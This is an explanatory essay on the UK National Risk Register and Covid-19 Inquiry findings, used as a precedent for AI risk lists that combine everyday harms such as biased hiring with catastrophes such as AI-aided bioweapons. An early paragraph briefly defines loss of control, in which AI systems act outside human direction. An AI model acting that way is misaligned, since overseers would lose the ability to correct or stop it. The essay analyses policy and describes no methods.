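# National risk registers as a precedent for listing everyday and catastrophic AI risks together

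## What is an all-hazards risk register, and why compare it with AI risk lists?

A national risk register is a government's list of the emergencies that could seriously harm a country, with estimates of how likely each is and how much damage it would do. The UK has published one since 2008, and the July 2026 edition covers 95 risks. The most significant ones in the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) range from heavy snow, flooding and power cuts to a pandemic of an unknown disease and chemical, biological or nuclear attacks.

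Lists of AI risks often include both everyday and catastrophic harms. The same framework may name a hiring tool that ranks women below equally qualified men and a chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon. The first is an example of algorithmic bias, the systematic unfair treatment of a group by an automated system. The second is an example of catastrophic misuse, in which people use AI to cause mass harm. Some lists add loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. Biased decisions already happen, and the people affected can complain about them. A mass-casualty attack aided by AI may never happen, but any preparation for one has to be done beforehand.

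Emergency planners and company boards have worked with lists that mix everyday and catastrophic risks for twenty years or more, so we can look at their record to see whether the frequent harms or the frightening ones take all the attention. The comparison has also become more relevant to policy. According to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency, the UK government announced on 12 October 2026 that it was preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued for a "whole-society approach to resilience". The government uses nearly the same phrase in its guide to the risk register, which covers hazards such as floods and blackouts.

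### The basic terms

A risk register is a maintained list of risks, usually with a description, a likelihood, an impact and a responsible owner for each. A primary school's register might list a boiler failure as fairly likely each winter but only a nuisance, with the caretaker responsible for it. It might also list a fire as unlikely but very serious, with the head teacher responsible.

An all-hazards approach means planning for the consequences that many emergencies share, instead of planning for each cause separately. A household that keeps a torch, bottled water and a charged battery does this on a small scale, because the kit is useful in a storm, a flood or a cyber attack on the grid. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* (2008), the first public edition, explains that when things go wrong, people have to deal with the consequences and not with the risks themselves. The method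 works only as far as the consequences overlap; a torch, for example, does not help against a virus.

A government can want a risk register while rejecting the all-hazards planning that often goes with it. In the United States, all-hazards planning means that federal, state and local agencies build common functions, such as warning, evacuation and shelter, and use them whether the cause is a hurricane, a chemical leak or an attack. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of national preparedness policy that was meant to move the country away from this approach. The same order, the White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025), also called for a National Risk Register within 240 days. The House Republican Policy Committee summarised the register's intended scope as natural and malign risks to national infrastructure.

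Enterprise risk management (ERM) is the practice of identifying, scoring and overseeing all of an organisation's risks in one process and reporting them to its leadership. A supermarket chain that uses ERM reports to the same board on the risks of shoplifting, payment system failure and fatal contamination of its own-brand food.

Enterprise risk management (ERM) covers more routine risks than a national register does. In 2008 the Cabinet Office included only emergencies serious enough to involve central government and expressly left out "everyday occurrences". The mildest risks in the UK register are therefore floods or snowfalls of national importance, rather than routine losses such as shoplifting. This matters for AI because a biased hiring decision is closer in frequency to shoplifting than to such a flood. National registers can show how officials treat rare emergencies alongside less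 rare ones, but ERM is the better precedent for listing routine harms alongside catastrophes.

Risks can also be acute or chronic. An acute risk is a discrete, time-bound event that needs an emergency response, such as a kitchen fire. A chronic risk is a long-term problem that gradually erodes security, the economy or a way of life, as damp gradually damages a house. The UK government classes floods and terrorist attacks as acute, and climate change, antimicrobial resistance and "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as chronic. Some entries on an AI list are easier to label than others. Bias in hiring looks chronic, a biological attack planned with a chatbot's help would be acute, and loss of control could plausibly be either.

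A tail risk is a possible loss that is unlikely in any given year but very large if it happens, such as a house fire for a family or pandemic influenza for a country. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, he was told in his first-day briefing that a flu pandemic had a 3% chance of happening in any given year, with 750,000 deaths in the bad case that officials used for planning. *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, includes these figures (Hallett, 2024). If the yearly chance holds steady at 3%, the chance of a pandemic within five years is about 14%.

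### The UK documents, 2005 to 2026

In 2005 the UK government produced the first National Risk Assessment, a classified document on possible domestic emergencies over the next five years. Officials revised it every year until 2014 and once more in 2016. The public National Risk Register followed in 2008. The Cabinet Office said it contained information "previously held confidentially within government" and was published to encourage debate and to help people prepare if they wished to.

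In 2010 the government added a second classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). The UK government's *Fact Sheet 2* explains that the NSRA extended the existing method to a 20-year horizon and to events overseas. The government kept both assessments for nine years, generally covering infectious disease in the domestic one. In 2019 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit then in charge of emergency planning, combined them under the NSRA name. The public register is now the external version of that single assessment.

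The UK government has since divided the material again, this time into acute and chronic risks. It limited the 2023 register to acute risks, and Owen (2023) reported in *Climate change dropped from government risk register* that AI was among the chronic risks removed. The government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 long-term risks. The latest register of acute risks, the *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026.

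### Three degrees of mixing

People who object to mixed lists may be objecting to different things. One is a shared list, in which a single document names all the risks. Another is a shared scale, which scores every risk by the same measure so readers can see which ranks higher. The third is shared resources, where one budget or team must cover every risk, so spending more on floods leaves less for pandemics.

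A government can list risks together without doing anything more to connect them. The 2008 register had a chart that placed groups of risks, including pandemic flu and severe weather, by relative likelihood and impact. The Cabinet Office left a terrorist attack with a nuclear device, which had no historical precedent, off the chart and mentioned it only in a note underneath. The register listed storms and a nuclear attack by terrorists without putting them on a common scale or in one budget. Under the British system, as Hallett describes it, each risk belongs to a single department, regardless of what else the register lists; pandemics belong to the Department of Health and Social Care.

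A government can also rank risks on one scale without letting rank alone decide how much it spends on each. In 2010 the UK government sorted its national security risks into three tiers by likelihood and impact. One entry in the top tier, for a major accident or natural hazard, gave both severe coastal flooding and an influenza pandemic as examples. The government warned that "higher priority does not automatically mean greater resources", because some capabilities cost more than others and some already had enough money. But it also said that the top tier as a whole would drive decisions about capabilities.

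Recent British spending on AI shows the same separation. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 ministers promised an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests powerful models before release, and £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. Both sums are tied to particular dangers, and adding or deleting a line about biased hiring in an AI framework would not obviously change either.

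Crowding out happens when one risk loses attention or money because another receives it. How it happens depends on how far the risks are mixed. If they share a budget, money spent on one is unavailable for the others. If they share a scale, low-ranked risks can lose out when officials plan only for those near the top. If they share only a list, they compete only for readers' limited time. That is a real limit for a minister or a board, but a much weaker form of crowding out. Anyone who argues against mixed lists because risks compete for money needs to show that those risks share a budget.

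### Three hypotheses

**Listing risks together crowds out work on rare catastrophes.** On this view, frequent risks take up the time and money because the harm they do is visible and recent. Hallett acknowledges that politicians may be tempted to deal with the problem in front of them rather than one that may never arrive. Good evidence for this view would be a fall in staff, money or exercises for a rare risk after it joined a mixed list, along with documents showing that officials moved the effort to more common risks. The case would be stronger if similar rare risks with their own programmes kept their funding over the same years.

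Wales offers only weak evidence of crowding out. In 2014 the Welsh Government's corporate risk register listed pandemic flu as one of five examples of national hazards and threats. By 2019 it did not cover pandemic flu specifically, and used the catch-all term "disruption event" for every kind of civil emergency. But the Welsh health department had pandemic flu in its own register, and a vaguer label doesn't show that money moved to flood defences.

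**Listing rare catastrophes alongside everyday risks gets them attention they would otherwise lack.** A pandemic that has not happened has no victims to lobby for preparation. When officials must revise a register every few years, they at least have to think about that risk and present it to people with more pressing business. Hancock's briefing, for example, described pandemic flu as "the government's highest risk" and cited the national risk register as the authority. That argument depended on comparing pandemic flu with other risks. The Cabinet Office had made a similar claim in 2008, saying that planners found registers useful because they could compare risks on a roughly like-for-like basis and decide which to plan for.

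This hypothesis would gain support if preparation for a risk began or grew after the risk went on the list, officials gave its rank as their reason, and comparable dangers off the list got less preparation. A line in a briefing is some evidence, but weak, because officials can pay attention to a risk without preparing for it.

**The list has little effect on what anyone does.** Hallett found that the UK's risk assessments were too weakly connected to its plans for dealing with those risks. Officials had taken the opposite position in the foreword to the Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019), the first merged edition, where they wrote that risk assessment "underpins everything we do". One of Hallett's examples comes from Northern Ireland, where the health department's own register for 2018/2019 carried a warning that inadequate planning might leave the health and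 care sector unable to respond to an emergency. Too little followed, and the inquiry heard that the department lacked the resources to do more.

Evidence for this hypothesis would include rankings that change while budgets don't, plans that look much the same for listed and unlisted risks, and spending that rises sharply after each disaster but barely changes after each new edition of the register.

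The competing hypotheses can each be right about a different stage. A list may get a catastrophe into a minister's briefing without adding to the stockpile. The fair test is therefore whether people wrote and rehearsed plans, bought equipment and hired staff, not how often they mentioned the risk.

No one appears to have tested experimentally whether a common risk list leads to better preparation than separate lists. That would require something like a set of similar regions, half with pandemics on the common list and half with a separate pandemic list, followed for enough years to see which prepared better. The only evidence is historical, and cause and effect are hard to separate in it. Officials list the risks that already worry them, so preparation that follows a listing may come from the worry rather than the list. The 2019 merger of two lists might have served as a before-and-after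 test, but Covid-19 arrived within months and changed much else at the same time. The removal of AI from the public register in August 2023 is also hard to interpret. Three months later the same government launched what is now the AI Security Institute, though anyone judging by the register alone would have concluded that ministers were losing interest in AI.

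## How does the UK register score a flood and a pandemic on one scale?

UK officials score both floods and pandemics by how likely a bad version of the event is within a fixed number of years and how much harm it would do. They then plot each risk on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood and impact bands. On the matrix for the July 2026 edition, the floods are one row below a pandemic and one column to its left.

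### From a hazard to a square on the grid

Government departments put forward the serious risks in their own fields, with advice from scientists, intelligence agencies, industry and local planners. The department that owns a risk is responsible for scoring it. The 2026 edition has 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. Letters on the chart mark different versions of one risk, such as tidal (53a), river (53b) and surface water (53c) flooding.

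The department then writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, the UK government assumes a two-week event in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. For a pandemic, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) assumes that half the population falls ill and that, of those people, 4% need hospital care and 2.5% die. In a population of about 67 million, that means roughly 33.6 million illnesses, 1.34 million hospital patients and 840,000 deaths.

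Officials use that figure for planning, not as a forecast. It leaves out any benefit from people changing their behaviour or from government measures to slow the disease. The pre-Covid entry for pandemic flu, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, was similar. It included the same 750,000 deaths as Matt Hancock's 2018 briefing, and assumed that up to half the population would have symptoms and up to 20% of workers would be absent for two or three weeks at the peak.

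A worst case is harder to write for a harm that never stops. In the 2019 assessment, the Cabinet Office's scenario for organised crime was "a significant increase in activity", though it acknowledged that the ordinary level harms people every day. A scenario for biased hiring would have the same problem. The government now assesses chronic risks separately.

Once the scenario is ready, officials estimate the chance that it will happen at least once within a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for malicious acts such as terrorism and cyber attacks, because those threats can change much more quickly. For hazards, officials rely mostly on records and models. For attacks, they weigh what the attackers want, what the attackers can do and how vulnerable the target is.

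They also score seven kinds of impact: on human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the environment and international order. In the 2025 edition each kind gets a score from 0 to 5, and officials combine the seven into one overall score from 1 to 5. These are the likelihood bands, with the 2025 thresholds for deaths and economic cost:

| Score | Likelihood within the window | Deaths | Economic cost |
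|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The 2026 edition uses the same likelihood bands and appears to use the same death thresholds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a "moderate" impact in that edition as up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds.

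Before officials plot a risk, experts from industry, charities, universities and government challenge its scores. Officials give each score a confidence rating. The 2025 edition shows the uncertainty as lines extending from the dot on each risk's own page, but not on the main chart.

The scales are logarithmic, with each band covering values about five times larger than the band before, so the grid balances likelihood against harm sensibly. For example, a 2% chance of 500 deaths and a 10% chance of 100 deaths both average 10 deaths, and the grid puts them one step apart on the same diagonal.

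### From a 3% yearly chance to a likelihood band

The 3% yearly chance of a flu pandemic in Hancock's briefing becomes about 14% over five years, because the chance of five years without one is 0.97⁵, or about 86%. That puts a flu pandemic in the 5–25% band.

The band covers yearly chances from about 1% to 5.6%, so an official who expects a pandemic once a century would give it the same score as one who expects a pandemic every 18 years.

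The two windows also mean that the same column stands for different yearly risks depending on whether someone intends the harm. A terrorist attack with a 14% chance over two years would go in the same column as the pandemic, but its yearly chance is about 7%, more than double the pandemic's. If officials measured the attack over five years and the threat stayed constant, its chance would be 31% and it would move to the top band. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* defends the common 1–5 scale because it allows "like-for-like comparison" between malicious and other risks. The shorter window is reasonable because nobody can forecast a terrorist group's plans five years ahead with much confidence.

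Multiplying the 3% by the 750,000 deaths gives 22,500 deaths a year, but this overestimates the average toll because it treats every pandemic as the worst case. The world had four flu pandemics in the century before the briefing, in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and none killed 750,000 people in Britain. The 3% looks like the chance of any flu pandemic, while 750,000 is the death toll of an extreme one.

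Suppose, for illustration, that one flu pandemic in ten killed 750,000 people in the UK and the rest killed 50,000 on average. The average pandemic would kill 120,000 people, and the yearly average would be 3,600 deaths, about a sixth of the first answer. Leaving out the extremes, however, makes the estimate too low. If one pandemic in a hundred killed 10 million people, that possibility alone would add about 3,000 deaths a year, and a reasonable worst case is designed to exclude it.

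The register's method should avoid the mismatch, because officials are supposed to estimate the likelihood of the scenario itself rather than of any pandemic. But a chance of at least 5% in five years implies a pandemic with 840,000 deaths at least about once a century, and Britain has not had one that deadly in the past hundred years. The scenario's assumption that countermeasures achieve nothing may explain part of the gap.

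### What the grid hides

The top impact band for deaths, which scores 5, starts just above 1,000 and has no upper limit. The 2025 pandemic scenario would kill about 840,000 people and also scores 5. If officials had continued the fivefold steps between bands, it would fall in a ninth band.

This explains how a flood can be placed so close to a pandemic on the grid. The 2026 floods have an impact score of 4 and a likelihood of 1–5%. If deaths alone determined the score, a 4 would mean at most 1,000 deaths, so a flood scenario's average toll over five years could not exceed 5% of that, or 50 deaths. The pandemic scenario has at least a 5% chance of causing 840,000 deaths, for an average toll of at least 42,000. Two risks whose squares touch at a corner can therefore differ in average toll by a factor of 840 or more.

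The chart in the government's guide to the 2026 edition also puts a pandemic in the same square as another risk, water infrastructure failure, at catastrophic impact and 5–25% likelihood. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article from BCI, a professional body for business continuity planners, calls them the two most severe risks facing the UK, based on the new register. The 2025 edition put water failure in the lowest impact row. The government says it raised the score to 5 after further analysis found much greater effects on essential services. This four-row jump suggests that an impact score can be very uncertain.

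Water failure and a pandemic may have reached the top row for different reasons. The 2015 edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* calculated overall impact by averaging five scores, for deaths, illness or injury, social disruption, economic harm and psychological effects. An event that scored 5 for deaths and 1 for everything else would have averaged only 1.8. In 2026 the overall score depends mainly on the most severe consequences. This makes it easier to spot a disaster that is extreme in one respect, but two risks that both score 5 may cause very different numbers of deaths.

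Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, criticised risk matrices more generally. Organisations were using them in areas ranging from terrorism to highway construction, but hardly anyone had rigorously tested whether they improved decisions. Cox argued that a matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks. It can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or rank two risks in the wrong order.

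The UK bands can rank two risks in the wrong order. Suppose a dam collapse has a 4.9% chance and would kill 190 people, while a factory fire has a 5.1% chance and would kill 45. Both have an impact score of 3, but the fire looks worse because it is one likelihood column further to the right. The expected toll is about 9.3 deaths for the dam and 2.3 for the fire, so a planner who funded the fire first because of its position would be choosing the risk with a quarter of the expected harm. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats a real example from Cox, in which a military standard's matrix produces the same kind of reversal for two fuel leakage hazards.

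Cox also worked out when a matrix's ratings can match the underlying numbers, a result that Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains for project managers. At a minimum, every risk rated high should have a larger expected loss than every risk rated low. A matrix cannot meet that condition if a high square shares an edge with a low one, because two risks on either side of the edge may be almost identical. The designer therefore has to put medium squares between high and low ones.

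Cox warned that when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a risk matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Lists that mix everyday and catastrophic risks usually have this pattern. Many organisations multiply the likelihood and impact band numbers to get a single score. Suppose a storm has a 30% chance of killing 30 people, and a pandemic has a 0.9% chance of killing 840,000. The storm scores 5 for likelihood and 2 for impact, and the pandemic scores 2 and 5, so both get 10, even though the expected toll is 9 deaths for the storm and 7,560 for the pandemic. The UK chart at least shows likelihood and impact separately, so a reader can see that only the pandemic is catastrophic.

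Talbot (2018), a consultant who defends matrices, accepts that they can mislead but finds them useful for keeping a workshop on track and presenting complicated information quickly. That seems a fair defence of matrices as a discussion aid, but it does not answer Cox's objection to using them to decide where money goes.

### What never reaches the grid

The choice of scenario can exclude a risk's catastrophic outcomes from its score. The 2025 entry for an accidental laboratory release involves an infectious influenza-type pathogen, but it assumes that officials identify the outbreak quickly, that it stays local and that antiviral drugs work. Officials therefore gave it an impact score of 2. If containment failed, the same accident could start a pandemic, which has an impact score of 5.

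The volcano entry has a similar gap. Its scored scenario is an ash cloud that severely disrupts flights for up to 15 days. The text also describes a less likely variation, a much larger eruption that would cause "widespread devastation" across the northern hemisphere, but the dot on the chart represents only the ash cloud.

Officials have also set a minimum likelihood for including a risk. In the classified assessments of 2014 and 2016, the threshold was a chance of 1 in 20,000 over five years, or about 1 in 100,000 per year. In 2019 it was 1 in 100,000 over one to two years, or between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000 per year. Much of the fivefold difference between the stated thresholds comes from the shorter window.

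A threshold based on likelihood alone takes no account of how bad an event would be. A disaster with a 1 in 200,000 chance each year of killing all 67 million people in the UK would cause an average of 335 deaths a year, yet it would have fallen below the threshold in 2014. A flood with a 1% chance each year of killing 1,000 people would cause an average of 10 deaths a year and would have qualified easily.

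Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who study catastrophic risks, argue that national risk assessments omit existential risks, meaning those that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The UK method makes such omissions likely because its worst-case scenarios leave out extremes, its likelihood threshold removes very rare events, and its impact score mainly counts harm within the UK, even when a disaster happens abroad. However, the government keeps some highly sensitive risks out of the public register, so the register doesn't fully show what officials have considered. The 2026 edition does include a nuclear miscalculation between other countries.

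The UK register has placed pandemics in its top row but may never score the most extreme scenarios, which matters for anyone using it as a model for AI risk lists.

### Ranking by preparedness, and the case for one scale

After the 2019 assessment, the Cabinet Office unit in charge of the method commissioned an outside review from the Royal Academy of Engineering in January 2021. The reviewers consulted more than 130 people and organisations that worked with the assessment, and the academy later set out the lessons in *Building resilience*.

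One recommendation was to write several scenarios for each risk. A flood may hit a city or farmland, last days or weeks, and may or may not knock out the power supply. Each version needs different equipment and staff, so a plan that suits one may fail in another. DHSC's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* now likewise says that no two pandemics are identical, even when the same pathogen causes them. Before Covid-19, UK planners had relied heavily on a single flu scenario.

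The academy also wanted officials to give less weight to likelihood. It proposed a grid with impact on one axis and preparedness on the other. Officials would start from a range of scenarios, estimate the harm each could do, and judge how ready the country was to prevent it, respond to it and recover from it. High-impact disasters that the country was poorly prepared for would get attention first. As the country bought equipment or trained staff, a risk would move across the grid, so a minister could see whether preparedness had improved since the last edition.

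Scoring preparedness instead of likelihood is attractive for rare catastrophes, because nobody has good data on how often an unprecedented event happens, but officials can count hospital beds or check whether a plan exists. However, if a country is equally unprepared for two equally harmful disasters and one is a hundred times more likely, it would be strange to ignore that difference when the budget is limited. The academy accepted that likelihood remains useful for natural hazards and for capabilities that a country cannot expand quickly. It also warned that officials might cut funding for likely risks because they were already well prepared for them. It tested the approach on a flooding scenario, but floods have far better likelihood data than most catastrophes, so the test cannot show how well the approach would work for a new disease or an AI system.

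The government accepted part of this advice. The academy says many of its recommendations went into the 2021/22 assessment, and the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* (2023) credits the review with changes to the 2023 register. By 2025 the pandemic entry included variations for a coronavirus, an enterovirus and a sexually transmitted infection. But the main chart in 2026 still plots impact against likelihood.

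When officials merged the two classified assessments in 2019, they said the new document would let them compare deliberate attacks with accidents, and domestic risks with international ones, for the first time. They expected this to reduce duplication and help them set priorities. Using the same impact criteria for every scenario, as set out in a document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, also makes it harder for a department to exaggerate its own risks by choosing its own measure of harm.

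Officials also used the scores to set planning targets, which did not depend on ranking the risks. The 2019 assessment illustrates this with made-up casualty figures of 50 for public disorder, 200 for an industrial accident, 400 for a terrorist attack and 1,000 for a flood. Officials take the largest number and ask planners to prepare for 1,000 casualties, whatever the cause. This only works if every department counts casualties in the same way. Once a scenario is in the assessment, its likelihood hardly matters for this purpose, because the most harmful scenario sets the target.

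Used this way, a common scale can help with rare disasters, because one severe scenario can raise the target for everyone. A region may train more ambulance crews to meet a target of 1,000 casualties, but the target does not provide a vaccine or a way to trace infections. Disasters that officials exclude at the start cannot raise the target.

In the 2019 assessment, pandemic flu, storms and heavy snow were among the risks that changed position on the matrix because of a new method. The assessment warned that some of these moves reflected no change in likelihood or impact, and its foreword told users to concentrate on the planning that follows from the risks "rather than where specific risks fall on the matrix".

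## Did ranking pandemic flu first prepare the UK for Covid-19?

UK officials consistently described pandemic flu as the country's most significant civil emergency risk from 2005 until the eve of Covid-19. Listing it with floods and snowstorms did not lead them to overlook it. They wrote a strategy for it, set up boards to manage the work and held exercises. But when Covid-19 arrived, ministers virtually abandoned the strategy at once, and the country had no testing and contact tracing system that it could expand quickly.

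Most of the evidence comes from Hallett's inquiry, which heard 68 witnesses and disclosed more than 18,000 documents to the groups taking part. She concluded that the UK was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency, although in 2019 many people in the UK and abroad thought it was among the best-prepared countries. She had the benefit of hindsight, and several of her witnesses had run the system she was judging. But letters, minutes and risk assessments from before 2020 support much of what she found.

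She criticised the risk assessments for neglecting people already vulnerable through poverty or poor health, which is a long-term problem. She also found that officials relied on a single scenario, gave too little thought to prevention, overlooked knock-on effects and failed to connect their assessments to practical plans.

### One flu scenario for every pandemic

Officials grouped similar dangers under one reasonable worst-case scenario, and before Covid-19 they had two such scenarios for infectious diseases in people. One was pandemic flu. The other was a new disease other than flu, but only on the scale of a "high consequence infectious disease", which typically kills a large share of the people it infects, may be hard to detect quickly and may have no effective treatment. Hallett published the figures from three editions of the classified assessments:

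| Edition | Flu: deaths | Flu: people ill | Other new disease: deaths | Other new disease: people ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

In 2019 the flu scenario had 4,100 times as many deaths as the scenario for a new disease, and officials had no scenario in between. By June 2023 the UK had recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving Covid-19, over 1,100 times the 2019 figure for a new disease but only a little over a quarter of the figure for flu. Officials had therefore imagined a death toll at least this large, but only from flu.

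The figure of 200 deaths was based on SARS, a coronavirus disease that emerged in China in late 2002. SARS infected about 8,100 people worldwide and killed 774. The UK had four cases and no deaths. In February 2013 an expert committee on dangerous pathogens advised the Department of Health that a new infectious disease was likely to emerge, but said it could not estimate the impact. The department used SARS as its only model anyway. Hallett calls this a significant error, because it implied that a new disease other than flu would not spread widely enough to cause a pandemic.

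Officials also made opposite assumptions about the response in the two scenarios. They calculated the flu deaths as if no countermeasure worked. For the new disease, they assumed in the 2019 assessment that the outbreak would be brought under control by basic contact tracing, which means finding the people a patient may have infected and asking them to stay away from others. Hallett infers from the similar death tolls that the earlier editions used the same assumption for the new disease.

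That assumption can make an enormous difference. Suppose each infected person infects two others. One case leads to more than a million new cases in the twentieth round of infection, if enough people remain susceptible. Now suppose tracing starts at 100 cases and cuts the average to 0.8 new infections per person. The outbreak dies out after about 500 cases in all. The gap between 200 and 820,000 deaths therefore reflects what officials expected the country to do, as well as how dangerous they thought each disease was. A planner who read only the death tolls could easily have missed this.

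The assessments also gave readers false reassurance about SARS. Between 2008 and 2019, officials repeatedly wrote in them that the health department had a national contingency plan for the disease, which would be the basis for handling any future outbreak. The inquiry asked for the plan but never received one, and Hallett isn't satisfied that it ever existed. She instead received an interim plan from December 2003 for the Health Protection Agency's own response, and a 2014 plan for MERS, another coronavirus disease, that Public Health England had marked as an internal document.

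It seems nobody who revised the SARS entry over those eleven years asked to see the plan. Listing existing protections in a register can be worse than leaving them out if no one checks them, because a busy reader will reasonably move on to a risk that looks less well covered.

### A strategy for coping with deaths

The Department of Health published the UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy in November 2011. It remained the only UK-wide pandemic strategy until Covid-19, and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also adopted it. It aimed to limit harm to health, society and the economy, and to keep the public's trust. Hallett does not object to these aims, and she commends the department for recognising that the damage would depend on the disease, the capacity of hospitals and other services, and how people behaved.

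The department made much the same assumptions about illness and deaths as the 2025 register, which imply up to 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million. Local planners were to prepare for 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks, or 5,000 to 7,500 a day at the peak. A government official who said before 2020 that the UK was well prepared meant that it could manage deaths on this scale, not that it could prevent them.

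The strategy stated that it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new flu virus in the country where it emerged or when it reached the UK. It predicted that local measures would have little effect on national spread and warned planners not to rely on them to gain time. Healthy people were to carry on with normal life as far as possible while taking basic precautions. The government would rely on voluntary compliance and use legal force only as a last resort.

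Public health specialists distinguish between mitigation and suppression, though they don't all define the terms the same way. Mitigation slows an epidemic and lowers its peak so that hospitals can cope better, but about as many people may eventually catch the disease. Suppression cuts transmission enough that the number of infections falls. The 2011 strategy described the effectiveness of mitigation as "not certain" and did not mention suppression.

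Officials may have been right that nobody could stop a flu pandemic. Hallett accepts that the success of either approach depends on the pathogen and on the medicines available. But the department also said planners could adapt the strategy for a disease such as SARS, which other countries had contained. Sir Christopher Wormald, the department's most senior official, told the inquiry about a belief that a country ready for flu was ready for anything. That belief applied all-hazards thinking to diseases. Hospitals need beds and nurses in either case, but a government that expects to contain a disease also needs laboratories, contact tracers and places for people to isolate. The flu strategy gave planners little reason to provide any of these on a national scale.

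The UK routinely traced contacts when someone brought a rare and dangerous infection into the country. Wormald said NHS England's programme for such diseases ran in parallel with pandemic planning. Hallett found no good reason why officials had kept the two apart. She argues that if they had planned for both together, they would have had a small working system ready to expand. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024), her one "vitally important" example of what had gone wrong was the lack of a test, trace and isolate system that could grow quickly.

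Matt Hancock told the inquiry that the "flawed doctrine" of accepting mass illness was a much bigger mistake than preparing for flu instead of a coronavirus. He had an obvious interest in blaming a strategy he inherited, and Hallett holds him partly responsible for leaving it in place for 18 months. But his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed. Sir Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, partly agreed. He thought officials had paid too little attention to stopping a pandemic, but said they also needed a practical plan in case everything else failed.

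John Edmunds, who models infectious diseases, traced the doctrine back to the worst-case scenario. Officials had left countermeasures out of the scenario because their effect would depend on the virus. That is sensible for estimating how many hospital beds or mortuary places a country might need, but dangerous when planners treat the resulting deaths as inevitable. In her 2010 review of the swine flu response, Dame Deirdre Hine had warned that people could mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction.

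Another warning came in October 2013, when Sir Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister, David Cameron. He recommended approving that year's risk assessment but said that departments used it unevenly to decide how to prevent emergencies, though fairly well to plan for handling them and clearing up afterwards. He raised the point with Cabinet Office officials twice in 2014 and told the inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". In March 2017 a new board overseeing the next assessment also discussed prevention. Its members thought it was an admirable aim but worried that pursuing it would make the document less agile.

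The strategy also offered too few choices. It included a table of proportionate responses to mild, moderate and severe outbreaks, but Hallett found the descriptions too vague to use. For a widespread outbreak, the table listed hospitals providing only emergency services, but didn't specify who should do what. She would have liked a range of responses to diseases that kill anywhere from 0.01% to 10% of patients, or more. If half of the UK's 67 million people fell ill, the lower rate would mean about 3,350 deaths and the higher one about 3.35 million. Closing every school might be an obvious step at the higher rate but absurd at the lower one, so ministers needed to consider what death rate would justify it before they had only days to decide.

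As the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the inquiry, the government improvised the lockdown. Ministers had no guidelines on when to impose one or what it should achieve.

### The costs of the response

A pandemic can cause further emergencies, and so can a government's attempts to stop it. A lockdown may save lives but close businesses. The government then borrows heavily to support people, which may leave less money for hospitals later. UK officials mostly assessed emergencies one at a time. In July 2019 Sir Patrick Vallance, Walport's successor, wrote to Katharine Hammond, head of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, that the new assessment did not capture well enough how one emergency could lead to another. Hammond agreed to explore the problem, but Covid-19 arrived within months.

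The economic response shows that a high rank did little to prepare departments that didn't own the risk. The Treasury had no economic strategy for a pandemic. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, said it planned only for the financial and economic emergencies it was responsible for. As far as he knew, no Western finance ministry had planned for telling a whole population to stay at home for months. UK output fell by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown, and Hallett cites an estimate that the government will spend more than £376 billion because of Covid-19.

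Osborne also argued that a contingency plan is useless if the country can't pay for it, and that sound public finances had allowed the government to borrow what it needed. He has a point, since the ability to borrow is an all-hazards capability, useful in almost any disaster. But officials must still decide whether to pay workers' wages, support firms or raise benefits. Catherine Little, a senior Treasury official, said her department lacked the resources to write detailed plans for every contingency. Hallett accepts that a rigid plan would have been of little use, but thinks the Treasury could have worked with health officials on a set of options for different kinds of pandemic.

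Richard Hughes, then chair of the government's independent economic forecaster, observed that pandemic risk had been at the top of government registers for a decade while economists paid it far too little attention. Anyone in the Treasury could have learned that pandemic flu ranked first, but it remained the health department's responsibility.

The health department could not make the Treasury or anyone else act. To get screening facilities at the border, it would have had to persuade the Home Office to provide them, and the trade and foreign affairs departments might have had reasonable objections. Hallett therefore wants the Cabinet Office, which has the prime minister's authority behind it, to lead preparation for any emergency that could affect the whole country.

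### What followed from the top rank

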